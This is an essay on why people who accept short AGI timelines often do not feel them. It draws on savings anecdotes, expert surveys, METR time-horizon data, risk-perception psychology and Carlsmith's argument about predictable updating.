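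Others have gone further. Rob Price reported in *Business Insider* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has less money each year than the year before. 不懂经 (2026) republished the report in Chinese in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* ("They've stopped paying into social security and are planning to spend all their savings"). Price also interviewed a researcher at a small safety lab, whom he calls Henry, who gave about even odds that within a few years AI would become powerful enough to threaten everyone's survival. Henry had sworn off dating and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He was also building a shelter against engineered diseases from a tent made for growing plants and some air filters, with three years' worth of food, and expected it to cost less than $10,000. He later bought land in California for a more permanent shelter.

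People also stop saving for cheerful reasons. Elon Musk has told people not to bother saving for retirement because AI will make everyone rich, though Fortune notes that he also expects social unrest and a crisis of meaning. In *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (Marketplace, 2023), the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon said they weren't saving for college for their children, then 8 and 6. A college savings plan felt absurd to them because they expected AI to be smarter than most people. They spent some of the money on an extra holiday. Soares expects extinction, Musk expects abundance and the Korineks expect college to lose its point, but all of them expect enormous change. Not saving is therefore evidence that someone expects AI to change their future, but little evidence of whether they are afraid.

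These stories show that some people's expectations affect their private lives. They are weak evidence about the staff of frontier developers, because Kokotajlo has left OpenAI and Soares left Google in 2014. They also don't show how common such behaviour is, because reporters look for people who have done something odd and are unlikely to interview an Anthropic engineer who still pays into a pension every month.

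### How much should someone with a 60% estimate save?

The other half of the inference, that people who keep saving don't really believe, is a mistake. Suppose someone is 60% sure that AGI will upend the economy before she retires and make her savings irrelevant, either because she is dead or because she is so well provided for that she doesn't need them. In the other 40% of cases, she grows old in a world much like this one and needs the money.

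A simple model gives an idea of how much. She has 100 units of money to divide between now and retirement, and saves *s* of them. Economists often assume that each doubling of what a person spends adds the same amount to her wellbeing, which makes wellbeing a logarithm of spending. If *p* is the probability that her savings will matter, she should choose *s* to maximise

ln(100 − *s*) + *p* ln(*s*)

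Saving one more unit lowers her wellbeing today by 1/(100 − *s*) and raises her later wellbeing by *p*/*s* on average. She should save until the two amounts are equal, at *s* = 100*p*/(1 + *p*).

If she ignored AGI altogether, *p* would be 1 and she would save 50. With a 60% chance of AGI making savings irrelevant, *p* is 0.4 and she should save about 29. That is a lot less than 50, but her account would still look like that of an ordinary person saving for retirement. Halving her savings would make sense only if she were more than two-thirds sure of AGI.

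The answer changes a good deal if she already has some income for her old age. Suppose that a state pension or an old account will provide her with 40 units whatever she does:

| Chance that savings will matter | Best amount to save, with no other pension | Best amount to save, with a pension of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 30 |
| 70% | 41 | 18 |
| 40% | 29 | 0 |
| 20% | 17 | 0 |

With the pension, her 60% estimate is enough to justify saving nothing. So someone may stop saving without being nearly certain, or keep saving while still believing in short timelines. Soares still has the account he opened when he worked at Google, and someone in his position who was much less sure than he is could also reasonably leave it alone.

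The model also assumes that AGI makes money irrelevant, and many people expect the opposite. Annapurna (2026) asked users of LessWrong, a forum where people often argue about AI, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* An early commenter replied that anyone who fears a permanent underclass has a reason to keep their savings. Another had become more careful with money, to get through the worst of whatever was coming. He added that even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%. If the woman with the 60% estimate thinks that money will still matter in half of the worlds with AGI, *p* rises to 0.7 and she should save 41. If she thinks that owning shares will matter more than ever, as Aschenbrenner presumably did, she may want to save more than someone who has never heard of AGI.

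Everyone who told Marketplace that an AI revolution was coming also admitted that they might be wrong, so they all had some reason to hedge. And people can carry on with ordinary life for reasons unrelated to probability. Soares likes an essay that C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 about living under the threat of atomic war. If the bomb was going to fall, it should find people playing tennis and not cowering under their desks. Nobody would accuse Lewis's tennis players of not believing in the bomb. (Soares would rather it found people lobbying for treaties.)

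A plan that never changed would be better evidence of a gap. If the woman saved 50 before she had heard of AGI, came to believe in it at 60%, and went on saving 50 without once thinking about it, then her belief hasn't affected her financial planning. Even so, she might just be someone who never looks at her pension. Nobody has published this kind of before-and-after record for staff at AI companies, and data on who is saving today can't replace it.

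### What surveys have measured

Researchers have asked many times what people believe about AGI, but no published survey appears to cover both what people at AI companies believe about it and what they feel about it.

In February 2026, the organisers of a private conference called the Summit on Existential Security polled attendees and published 59 responses in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 25% chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. About a fifth gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030. The organisers also asked about extinction risk and where money should go, but not whether respondents could picture 2033 or had made plans for it. Almost the only sign of feeling is in the comments below the results, where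 one commenter put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35% and added a sad-face emoji.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was far larger, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and their answers varied much more. Half of their median dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120, whereas half of the safety leaders' dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036. So a large part of the research field, at least in 2023, didn't accept the argument for short timelines. If those researchers didn't feel that advanced AI was imminent, their feelings matched their beliefs.

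*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that comes closer to surveying the right people. Each month it surveys experts, including technical staff at frontier developers, as well as forecasters with good track records and the public. It tracks "quantified beliefs". In the spring of 2026 its organisers asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that the median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, while the forecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. All three groups expected the length of task AI could do at that success rate to rise from an hour and a half in April to between three and four hours by the end of the year.

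The panel already has half of the data needed to measure the gap, because it has dated probabilities for specific feats from people whose answers it can follow over time. The organisers would only have to ask the same people after each feat how much it had surprised them. If people who had given a feat 80% were as startled as people who had given it 20%, that would be much better evidence of the gap than any essay.

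In May 2026, METR asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They put the figure at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. So they thought the multiplier had grown by about 50% in one year and would grow by only 25% in the next. Their felt expectations may be lagging behind the trend, because they half-assume that the strange part is over. They could equally be making a sensible guess that the easy gains come first. Nobody can tell which without knowing the respondents' timelines.

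The numbers are uncertain in any case. METR (2026) suspects that the highest estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, probably because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. Surveys of feelings about AGI will have the same problem, because people who have read about the gap between accepting short timelines and feeling them will answer differently from people who haven't.

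### Uncertainty, or going along with colleagues

Carlsmith, Pachocki and Aschenbrenner all wrote about their earlier feelings from memory, Carlsmith looking back up to ten years and Pachocki three. None of them has published a diary from the time. People who have come to feel strongly about something tend to remember having felt less about it than they did, and describing that change is also a good way to make others feel it. All three are also unusually good at describing their own thoughts and feelings, which is why people quote them, while most engineers have never tried to.

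There are also two ways a person could sincerely describe a gap, or appear to have one, even though her feelings match her beliefs.

She may just be uncertain. If she gives normality a 40% chance, a gut that expects it is partly right. Her true estimate may also be lower than the one she gives. People often state the number that comes out of an argument and keep their doubts about the argument to themselves. Suppose that she thinks AGI has a 60% chance if the usual reasoning about trends is sound and 10% if it isn't, and privately gives the reasoning even odds of being sound. Her overall credence is

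0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

If someone says short timelines are 60% likely but feels as she would if she thought they were 35% likely, her feelings are accurate and the number she gave is wrong. For years, Carlsmith took his lack of gut conviction as a hint that his reasoned view should be more sceptical.

Uncertainty explains calm better than it explains surprise. It can account for a researcher who sleeps soundly with a 60% estimate, but it has trouble explaining Carlsmith's reaction to the simulated village. He would have been very confident of the event and learned almost nothing from it, yet he felt his view of the world shift. He accepts that people can reasonably update on something they expected if they weren't sure of it, but thinks a jump from "it's probably fake somehow" to "it's actually real" is too big for that. His experience with language models is less clear-cut. He had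 expected them to improve fast but doesn't mention having predicted how good they would be by 2023, so some of his surprise may have been reasonable.

Or she may not believe it at all, and may say it because everyone around her does. Sharon Korinek said that most people looked at her family as if they were crazy. At a frontier developer, a new employee who said that AGI was fifty years away would probably get the same look. In some circles people have to profess short timelines to be taken seriously, and they can conform without noticing. A critic of the summit survey similarly complained that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with them, given them memos by prominent members of the group to read, and then polled them. One of those involved replied that many had probably answered before they read the memos. That reply doesn't address the influence of having had the same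 friends for years.

The usual test of whether people hold a belief only to fit in is whether they will make sacrifices for it when nobody is watching. Aschenbrenner's borrowed money, Soares's empty decade and Henry's tent all pass, but these are mostly people who appear to feel that advanced AI is imminent. The puzzling group talks about 2028, lives as though it will never come, and has made no sacrifice that an outsider could check. Carlsmith is an exception. He gave years of his working life to a danger that he says didn't feel real to him, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that just to fit in. The existing evidence can't settle how many of the people now discussing short timelines at AI companies are like him and how many have only picked up the local way of talking.

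## Why might the feeling lag behind the argument?

Psychologists have studied similar gaps for decades. People who accept the statistics on floods, climate change or epidemics often fail to worry about them, and several lines of research help to explain why. None of the studies described here tested AI researchers. Most of the participants were students or paid online workers, and the studies concerned gambles, electric shocks and the coronavirus. The results can suggest why someone like Carlsmith believed one thing and felt another, but they can't show that this was the reason.

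### Reading about it and living through it

People treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students at the Technion choose between gambles for small sums. One choice was between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, which is worth slightly more on average. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who pressed the buttons. The rare event, getting nothing, put off the students who had read about it much more than those who had tried the gamble.

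The same thing happened when the rare event was a prize. Given a choice between a 10% chance of 32 points and a certain 3 points, 48% of the readers gambled, but only 20% of the button-pressers did. The typical button-presser had tried the gamble about seven times, and 18 out of 25 had never seen it win. Recent results also had more influence than older ones. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%, so a rare event seen early on could have less influence on the final choice.

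Someone who accepts short timelines has learned about AGI from charts and arguments, but her own experience is of days on which it didn't arrive. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within three years, with the same chance each day until it does. That daily chance is about 1 in 1,200, so even if she is right, she should expect almost every day before AGI arrives to pass without it.

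Critics of the 2004 study, notably Fox and Hadar, argued that many participants had simply drawn unlucky samples. Students who never saw the 32-point prize had no reason to think it existed. Barron and Ursino (2013) argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that unlucky samples didn't fully explain the effect. The dispute matters for AI because anyone who has read the argument for short timelines, unlike those students, knows that the unseen outcome is possible. But people can underweight a rare event even when they know the odds. Given a written choice between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend at first to accept the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds of choosing and seeing the result, they come to prefer the gamble.

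The odds on these buttons stay the same, but AI models improve every few months, so an uneventful day in 2026 is poor evidence about 2028. Another difference is that Hertwig and colleagues recorded people's choices rather than their feelings, and a person can choose as if something won't happen while feeling quite nervous about it.

Elke Weber, who took part in the 2004 study, used its results in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) to help explain why global warming didn't yet frighten most people. She argued that people come to feel at risk through repeated personal exposure to bad outcomes or, less effectively, by thinking about statistics from experts. Few Americans had noticed any harm from warming by 2006, so most had only the statistics. Climate scientists were more worried, and Weber suggested that this was because their work had exposed them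 to the changes in places like the Arctic, they had better data, and they were trained to rely on data.

By this reasoning, staff at frontier developers should start to feel that AGI is near before people who only read about it do, because they watch new models do new things. The comparison is imperfect, because a scientist who watches Arctic ice melt is seeing global warming itself, while an engineer who watches a model finish a day's work is seeing something well short of AGI and has to infer the rest from the same charts as everyone else.

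### What feelings respond to

Weber had also co-written *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), a widely cited review of research on risk and emotion. It argued that people react to a risk in two ways at once. When they reason about it, they consider how likely it is and how bad it would be. Their feelings depend more on how vividly they can picture it and how soon it will happen, and respond surprisingly little to its probability.

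An experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee shows how little feelings can respond to changes in probability. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid losing $20, and on average offered $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Others would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a short, painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The pattern was similar for pleasant prospects. Students were less sensitive to the odds of winning a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Paris and Rome than to the odds of winning $500 off their tuition. The finding about pleasant prospects is relevant because many people who expect AGI look forward to it.

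Loewenstein and colleagues explain these results by saying that emotions respond largely to mental images, and an image doesn't show how likely an event is. Someone daydreaming about winning the lottery pictures much the same thing whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Similarly, if a researcher raises her estimate of the chance of AGI within three years from 20% to 60%, what she pictures when she thinks about AGI may stay the same.

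Their review also describes a finding about insurance that resembles the felt-belief gap. People are much more likely to insure against floods and earthquakes if they have been through one or know someone who has. This difference persists after researchers account for how likely people think a disaster is. So two homeowners can give the same estimate of a flood, and the one who has been through a flood is more likely to buy the policy. No one has been through AGI or knows someone who has, so by analogy most people who accept the argument would be in the position of the homeowner who has only read about floods.

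But this theory predicts that feelings can be too strong as well as too weak. The people who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock were feeling too much, if anything. Someone who gives AGI a 2% chance but imagines it vividly could be far more excited or frightened than that probability warrants. The theory explains a lack of feeling about AGI only if people find AGI hard to picture. Carlsmith did, but a person who grew up on science fiction may not.

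### Three years away

Fear also rises as an event gets closer, even when its probability stays the same. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people knew that a strong electric shock was coming in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, and those with 12 minutes to wait had the lowest average heart rates. In another, Ned Welch, who co-wrote the review, offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, Welch let everyone reconsider. Six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. Nine volunteers is a very small sample, but the result will be familiar to many people who have agreed to give a speech several months ahead.

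The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed an explanation that doesn't require fear. They argued that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Weber gives the example of someone invited to speak at a conference, who thinks about the honour and the interesting topic two years ahead, but about packing, getting a taxi and finishing the talk when the flight is about to leave. Earlier work by Trope and Liberman found that practical considerations, such as whether one has the time, matter more as an event approaches. Weber adds that emotions attach mostly to concrete details, so distant events leave people relatively unmoved.

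This partly fits AGI, since a person who expects it in three years is thinking about something further off than the conference, and "AI that matches people across most intellectual work" is a very abstract description. But most of the abstraction may have nothing to do with the date. People know what a conference involves and can fill in the details, whereas even specialists disagree about what would count as AGI, so a person might still have nothing concrete to picture the week before it arrived.

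Researchers could test whether distance is the main reason people don't feel that AGI is near. Lifland and colleagues expect their Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, little more than a year away at most. If distance is the main reason, people who share this forecast should feel this nearness much more strongly than they did when their forecast was 2030, and more strongly than colleagues whose forecast is still 2030. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the laboratory results don't help much, since three years is more than 100,000 times as long as 12 minutes.

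### Twenty-seven hours, doubling every 3.6 months

A person might also fail to feel what is coming because she misjudges how fast it is coming. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would reach

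27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

which is almost seven working weeks. Most people don't do this calculation in their heads. They notice how much has changed in the past year and expect about as much again. At the same rate of doubling, the horizon a year earlier would have been 2.7 hours, so it would have grown by about 24 hours, and another 24 would bring it to only 51. That is a little over one working week. Starting from a real measurement makes hardly any difference. In late 2025 the best model on METR's chart managed about five hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and a straight line from there reaches 49. (METR's newer tasks are harder, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.)

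Psychologists have known for half a century that people do even worse than a straight line. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed in 1975 that when people continue a growing series by intuition, they take account of only a small part of the growth. If the series follows

y = e^(bx)

each step multiplies it by e^b. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe how people in the earlier study had continued such series. They behaved as if each step multiplied the number by

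αe^(βb)

where α was 1 or slightly more, and β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person who should expect something to double five times, and so to become 32 times as large, would expect it merely to double. As the title of the later study indicates, showing people more of the series didn't help, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to develop a feel for AI progress by watching it for longer.

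| Way of looking a year ahead from 27 hours | Expected horizon |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | about 89 hours |
| Straight line through the past year's gain | about 51 hours |
| Intuition, with β at 0.2 | about 43 hours |

The seven-month figure comes from METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Someone who thinks the recent acceleration won't last can therefore expect far less than 270 hours without misunderstanding exponential growth. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes).

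The best evidence that people can correct the mistake comes from the pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases for each of the previous five days, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they knew roughly how big the problem was but not how fast it was growing. In the second study, a three-sentence warning about the mistake made the guesses more accurate and increased support for social distancing.

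The third study is the most relevant to AI. Every participant learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Some answered directly, while others worked up to the answer in three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and that group was more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Those who answered directly knew the doubling time but hadn't taken in what it implied. Someone could work through METR's trend in the same way, which gives 54 hours by early March 2027, 108 by late June and 216 by mid-October.

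But AI researchers already have much of the help that these participants lacked. They usually see growth expressed as a doubling time, which *Intuition and exponential growth* reports reduces the error. Among people told that infections were growing by 26% a day, 90% were biased, and the median guess was 15,000 when the right answer was about a million. Among those told that infections doubled every three days, 67% were biased, and the median guess was 256,000. Researchers also tend to plot progress on logarithmic charts, where steady doubling makes a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, people who saw such charts made predictions close to the target, while those who saw ordinary charts underestimated badly.

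Cotra's own forecasts suggest that specialists make mistakes other than assuming linear growth. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, used the doubling time to predict that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A model released in February was already at about 12 hours, so by March she thought her forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, but it came from harder tasks, so it doesn't prove that her first forecast was better.

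Hours are also a doubtful thing to extrapolate. The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more general objection that AI ability has no proper unit. Unlike one more degree Celsius, one more point on a benchmark may represent a large improvement or almost none. Someone with a gut feeling that progress will be steady may therefore be wrong about METR's hours and still roughly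 right about how much more useful next year's models will be.

Misjudging growth is usually a mistake in explicit belief, because people who make it give the wrong number when asked. It can explain a gap between belief and feeling only in someone who calculates 270 hours and still expects 51. Lammers and colleagues studied something close to this in participants who knew the doubling time but hadn't worked out what it implied. They didn't ask how anyone felt, so we can't tell from their results whether the people who worked through the steps also became more alarmed.

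### Getting used to it

Experience can dull a feeling as well as create it. Weber thought that seeing the effects of warming had made climate scientists more worried, but in the same article she notes that technical experts consider nuclear power much less risky than the public does, and puts this down to familiarity. The difference may be in what these experts see. Scientists in the Arctic see damage, while nuclear engineers mostly see plants that work. (The engineers also know more about the plants, so they may just be right.)

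Staff at frontier developers see striking new abilities before anyone else, and then see life go on as usual the next day. *Risk as Feelings* describes a similar pattern in animals that have learned to fear a tone that comes before a shock. If the tone keeps sounding and no shock follows, the fear fades. For a person who once thought that an AI capable of writing software would mean the end of normal life, every remarkable demonstration followed by an ordinary week is like another tone without a shock. But a single new shock can bring the animal's fear back. If expectations about AI work the same way, which nobody has tested, someone could be calm for years until one event brought the feeling back all at once.

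The researcher who told colleagues that a model had solved her two-week problem will probably be giving it such problems routinely by the autumn, and complaining when it is slow. Getting used to the model doesn't mean she has stopped expecting better ones. After a few years of astonishing releases, she may be calm about the next one because she fully expects to be astonished again. From outside, her calm would look much the same as that of someone who has stopped noticing the trend.

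Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing new employees with experienced ones who give the same timeline. The experienced staff should be planning for AGI more seriously than the newcomers if contact with AI mainly makes it vivid, and less seriously if contact mainly makes it ordinary. The comparison would have to account for who stays, because someone who felt that AGI was near and couldn't bear it may have left.

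### The comparison with early 2020

People who describe this gap in themselves often compare it with the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. One reader of Carlsmith's essay remembered being in New York when the city officially had a handful of cases. A friend had convinced them that hundreds of thousands of people would die. The reader saw from Italy that New York could go from a few cases to hundreds within a month, emailed the university to ask for remote classes, and warned their parents to be careful. Yet none of it felt real until the university closed, which came as a shock. The reader said their experience with AI risk had been similar.

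People like the comparison to early COVID-19 because the threat was growing exponentially but existed mainly as statistics, and daily life looked normal until it suddenly changed. In March 2020 the number of American cases rose from a few dozen to 200,000. Someone who had done the arithmetic in February could have been right about all of this and still felt nothing.

But AI ability, as Lewis argues, isn't something people can count, unlike coronavirus cases. Epidemiologists also knew that cases were doubling because each infected person infects others, and that the growth would end when people stayed at home or the virus ran out of people to infect. AI improves because companies keep buying chips and running experiments, and forecasters such as Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how long that can keep producing gains. Cases were also doubling every three days, while METR's horizon doubles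 about every 110 days, which gives people much more time to think but also to get used to each new model.

New Yorkers could also look at Italy, where the same disease was a few weeks ahead, but no country already has AGI. For people outside the frontier developers, the nearest equivalent is the staff who test unreleased models, and they can report only on the next model. The reader's feelings changed on the day the university closed, and there may be no such day for AGI. If Brockman is right that AGI arrives in bits and pieces, people could get used to each piece before the next one comes.

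People also remember 2020 because the alarming forecasts turned out to be right. Swine flu spread around the world in 2009 too, but was much milder than many had feared. Plenty of people must have accepted the warnings that year and felt nothing in particular, but they have no reason to tell the story now.

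## Should gut feeling be brought into line with explicit belief?

Carlsmith thinks that people who can tell their gut feeling will later catch up with their explicit beliefs should take that into account now. In his May 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he treats the lag as a mistake in reasoning that he made himself. Suppose a woman is calm about AI, expects a much stronger model soon, and knows that using it will alarm her. If the model turns out much as she expects, using it will teach her very little, so Carlsmith asks why she should wait for it before changing her mind.

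Most of his examples are about the probability that AI causes a disaster, but the reasoning works for any probability, including that of AGI arriving by a given date.

### Predictable direction, zero average

People sometimes say that a rational person can never foresee which way she will change her mind, because she would already have done so. Carlsmith shows that this is wrong. Suppose she is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper that will tell her. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to go up. But it can rise by only one point, to 100%, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out:

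0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−99) = 0

This is a *predictable update*, a change of belief whose direction she could have foreseen, and there is nothing wrong with it. But the average change must be zero, so her credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its probability. Carlsmith worries that people who half-remember this rule will overcorrect. Someone who is 95% sure of a Trump victory might jump to 100% to avoid having to update again, even though the remaining 5% is the chance that she is wrong.

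His main example is a future model, which he called GPT-6 when no such thing existed. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. If it is, she will put the probability of disaster at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence today should therefore be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

She will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance her credence will rise by 8 points. But there is a 20% chance it will fall by 32 points, so the average change is still zero.

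The trouble starts when she judges the scary-smart model from a distance. She knows in the abstract that it would be bad news, but can't picture it, so she guesses that she would put disaster at 20% if it came and 10% if it didn't:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18

Then the model arrives, as she had thought it would, and her estimate rises to 50%. If she could have foreseen that reaction, her earlier estimate of 18% was 24 points too low. She had forecast the technology well but misjudged what she would think of it.

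The same thing can happen with timelines. An engineer might say she would give AGI before 2030 a 20% chance if next year's model could run a research project unaided. Then she watches a model do it and finds herself saying 50%.

### A bet that exposes the mistake

Carlsmith uses a bet to show that the two sets of numbers are inconsistent. The bet involves a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a disaster, and he sets aside the problem that nobody would be around to collect. He offers to buy one from her for $30, but only if the model turns out to be scary smart. She thinks the ticket would then be worth $20, so she agrees and expects to make $10. When the model comes out and is scary smart, she puts the chance of disaster at 50%, so she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

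A bookmaker could then offer to sell the ticket back to her for $45. She would accept, since she thinks it is worth more. Having received $30 and paid $45, she has lost $15 whether or not a disaster happens. If the model had been disappointing, there would have been no deal, so she could lose money but never make any. A side bet at her own odds, in which she wins $2 if the model is scary smart and pays $8 if it isn't, would make a loss certain. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and usually take it as a sign that someone's credences are inconsistent.

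The bet shows that 20% and 50% can't both be right about the same situation, but it doesn't show which is wrong, since a woman who panicked at the sight of a harmless model would lose the same amount of money. The bet also shows a fault only in someone who could have known how she would react.

### How much a credence can grow

Carlsmith also gives a rule that is easy to apply to oneself. A person should never think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that her credence will grow *x*-fold. It follows from the average. Suppose her credence is *p*, and the chance that it will grow to at least *x* times *p* is *q*. Those cases alone contribute at least *q* × *xp* to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so

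*q* × *xp* ≤ *p*, and therefore *q* ≤ 1/*x*

Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should be at least 80% sure that her estimate will never reach 50%. If that sounds overconfident to her, her 10% estimate is too low.

The rule is hardest to follow for people whose probabilities are very close to 0% or 100%. David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical about the dangers of AI, once put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called even that too generous. Anyone who really held that credence would have to think there was less than a 1-in-50,000 chance that it would ever reach 1%. A slight shiver on first using an impressive new model could be enough to break the rule. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

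Carlsmith had broken the rule too. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives slightly under an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. This implied that if he saw a machine that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that it wouldn't lead to catastrophe. When he imagined seeing one, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk, a change that should have had less than an even chance of happening under his own rule.

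He thinks that people whose old estimate was silly should say "oops" and replace it, rather than keep it for the sake of consistency. He also makes fun of applying the rule too strictly, since nobody has a fully worked-out set of probabilities in their head. In an imaginary dialogue, someone demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40, and the questioner triumphantly points out that such a large change should have been almost impossible.

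This matters for feelings about AI because they go up and down. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the whole argument seems suspiciously specific to him. One of his readers calculated that, under the rule, someone at 20% should have at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%, so ten such round trips should have less than a 0.5% chance. Someone who expects to change her mind after every new model and change it back two weeks later should probably settle on something in between. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whose ideas Carlsmith drew on, suggested a kinder explanation: people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days.

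### The river and the waterfall

Growing steadily more worried can be reasonable. In Grace's example, a woman in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. She thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. She is therefore 80% sure that she will pass the place where the sign would be, see nothing, and raise her estimate to 10%. She can foresee becoming more afraid of dying, even though she will still think it unlikely.

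Carlsmith thinks some sensible views about AI are like this. Someone who expects AGI, thinks it carries a small risk, and sees no way to rule the risk out in advance should grow more worried as AGI gets closer and relax only once it has gone well. But in the river example, her estimate should rise only from 8% to 10%. If she sees no sign and jumps to 50%, either she has learned something else or she never really believed in the waterfall.

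People should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2035 should expect to become more confident of it, because each year without a slowdown rules out one way she could be wrong. Someone who thinks it unlikely should expect to become more doubtful. A sceptic who has had to raise her estimate after every major release since 2022 should ask why the evidence keeps moving her away from her view.

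### The forecasters who moved in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Over the next fortnight, several well-known forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but wasn't impressed by the timing. He wrote that many of them felt like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what the forecasters had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

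This can be checked in principle. A piece of evidence can multiply a person's credence in a claim by at most 1 divided by the probability she gave the evidence beforehand, however strongly it favours the claim. If she fully expected the evidence, it can hardly raise her credence.

| Probability she gave to the evidence | Highest her credence can go, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
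| 25% | 80% |
| 4% | 100% |

If she had thought the evidence only 4% likely before she saw it, the evidence alone could explain almost any change in her belief. But if she had thought it 80% likely, it couldn't explain a rise in her belief from 20% to 60%, and late realisation would be a likely explanation.

Of the three forecasters considered here, only Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has published enough to apply the test. Even its most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up like the one the group inferred from METR's report, so its forecasts had plenty of room to change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds at that time of a Superhuman AI Researcher before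 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

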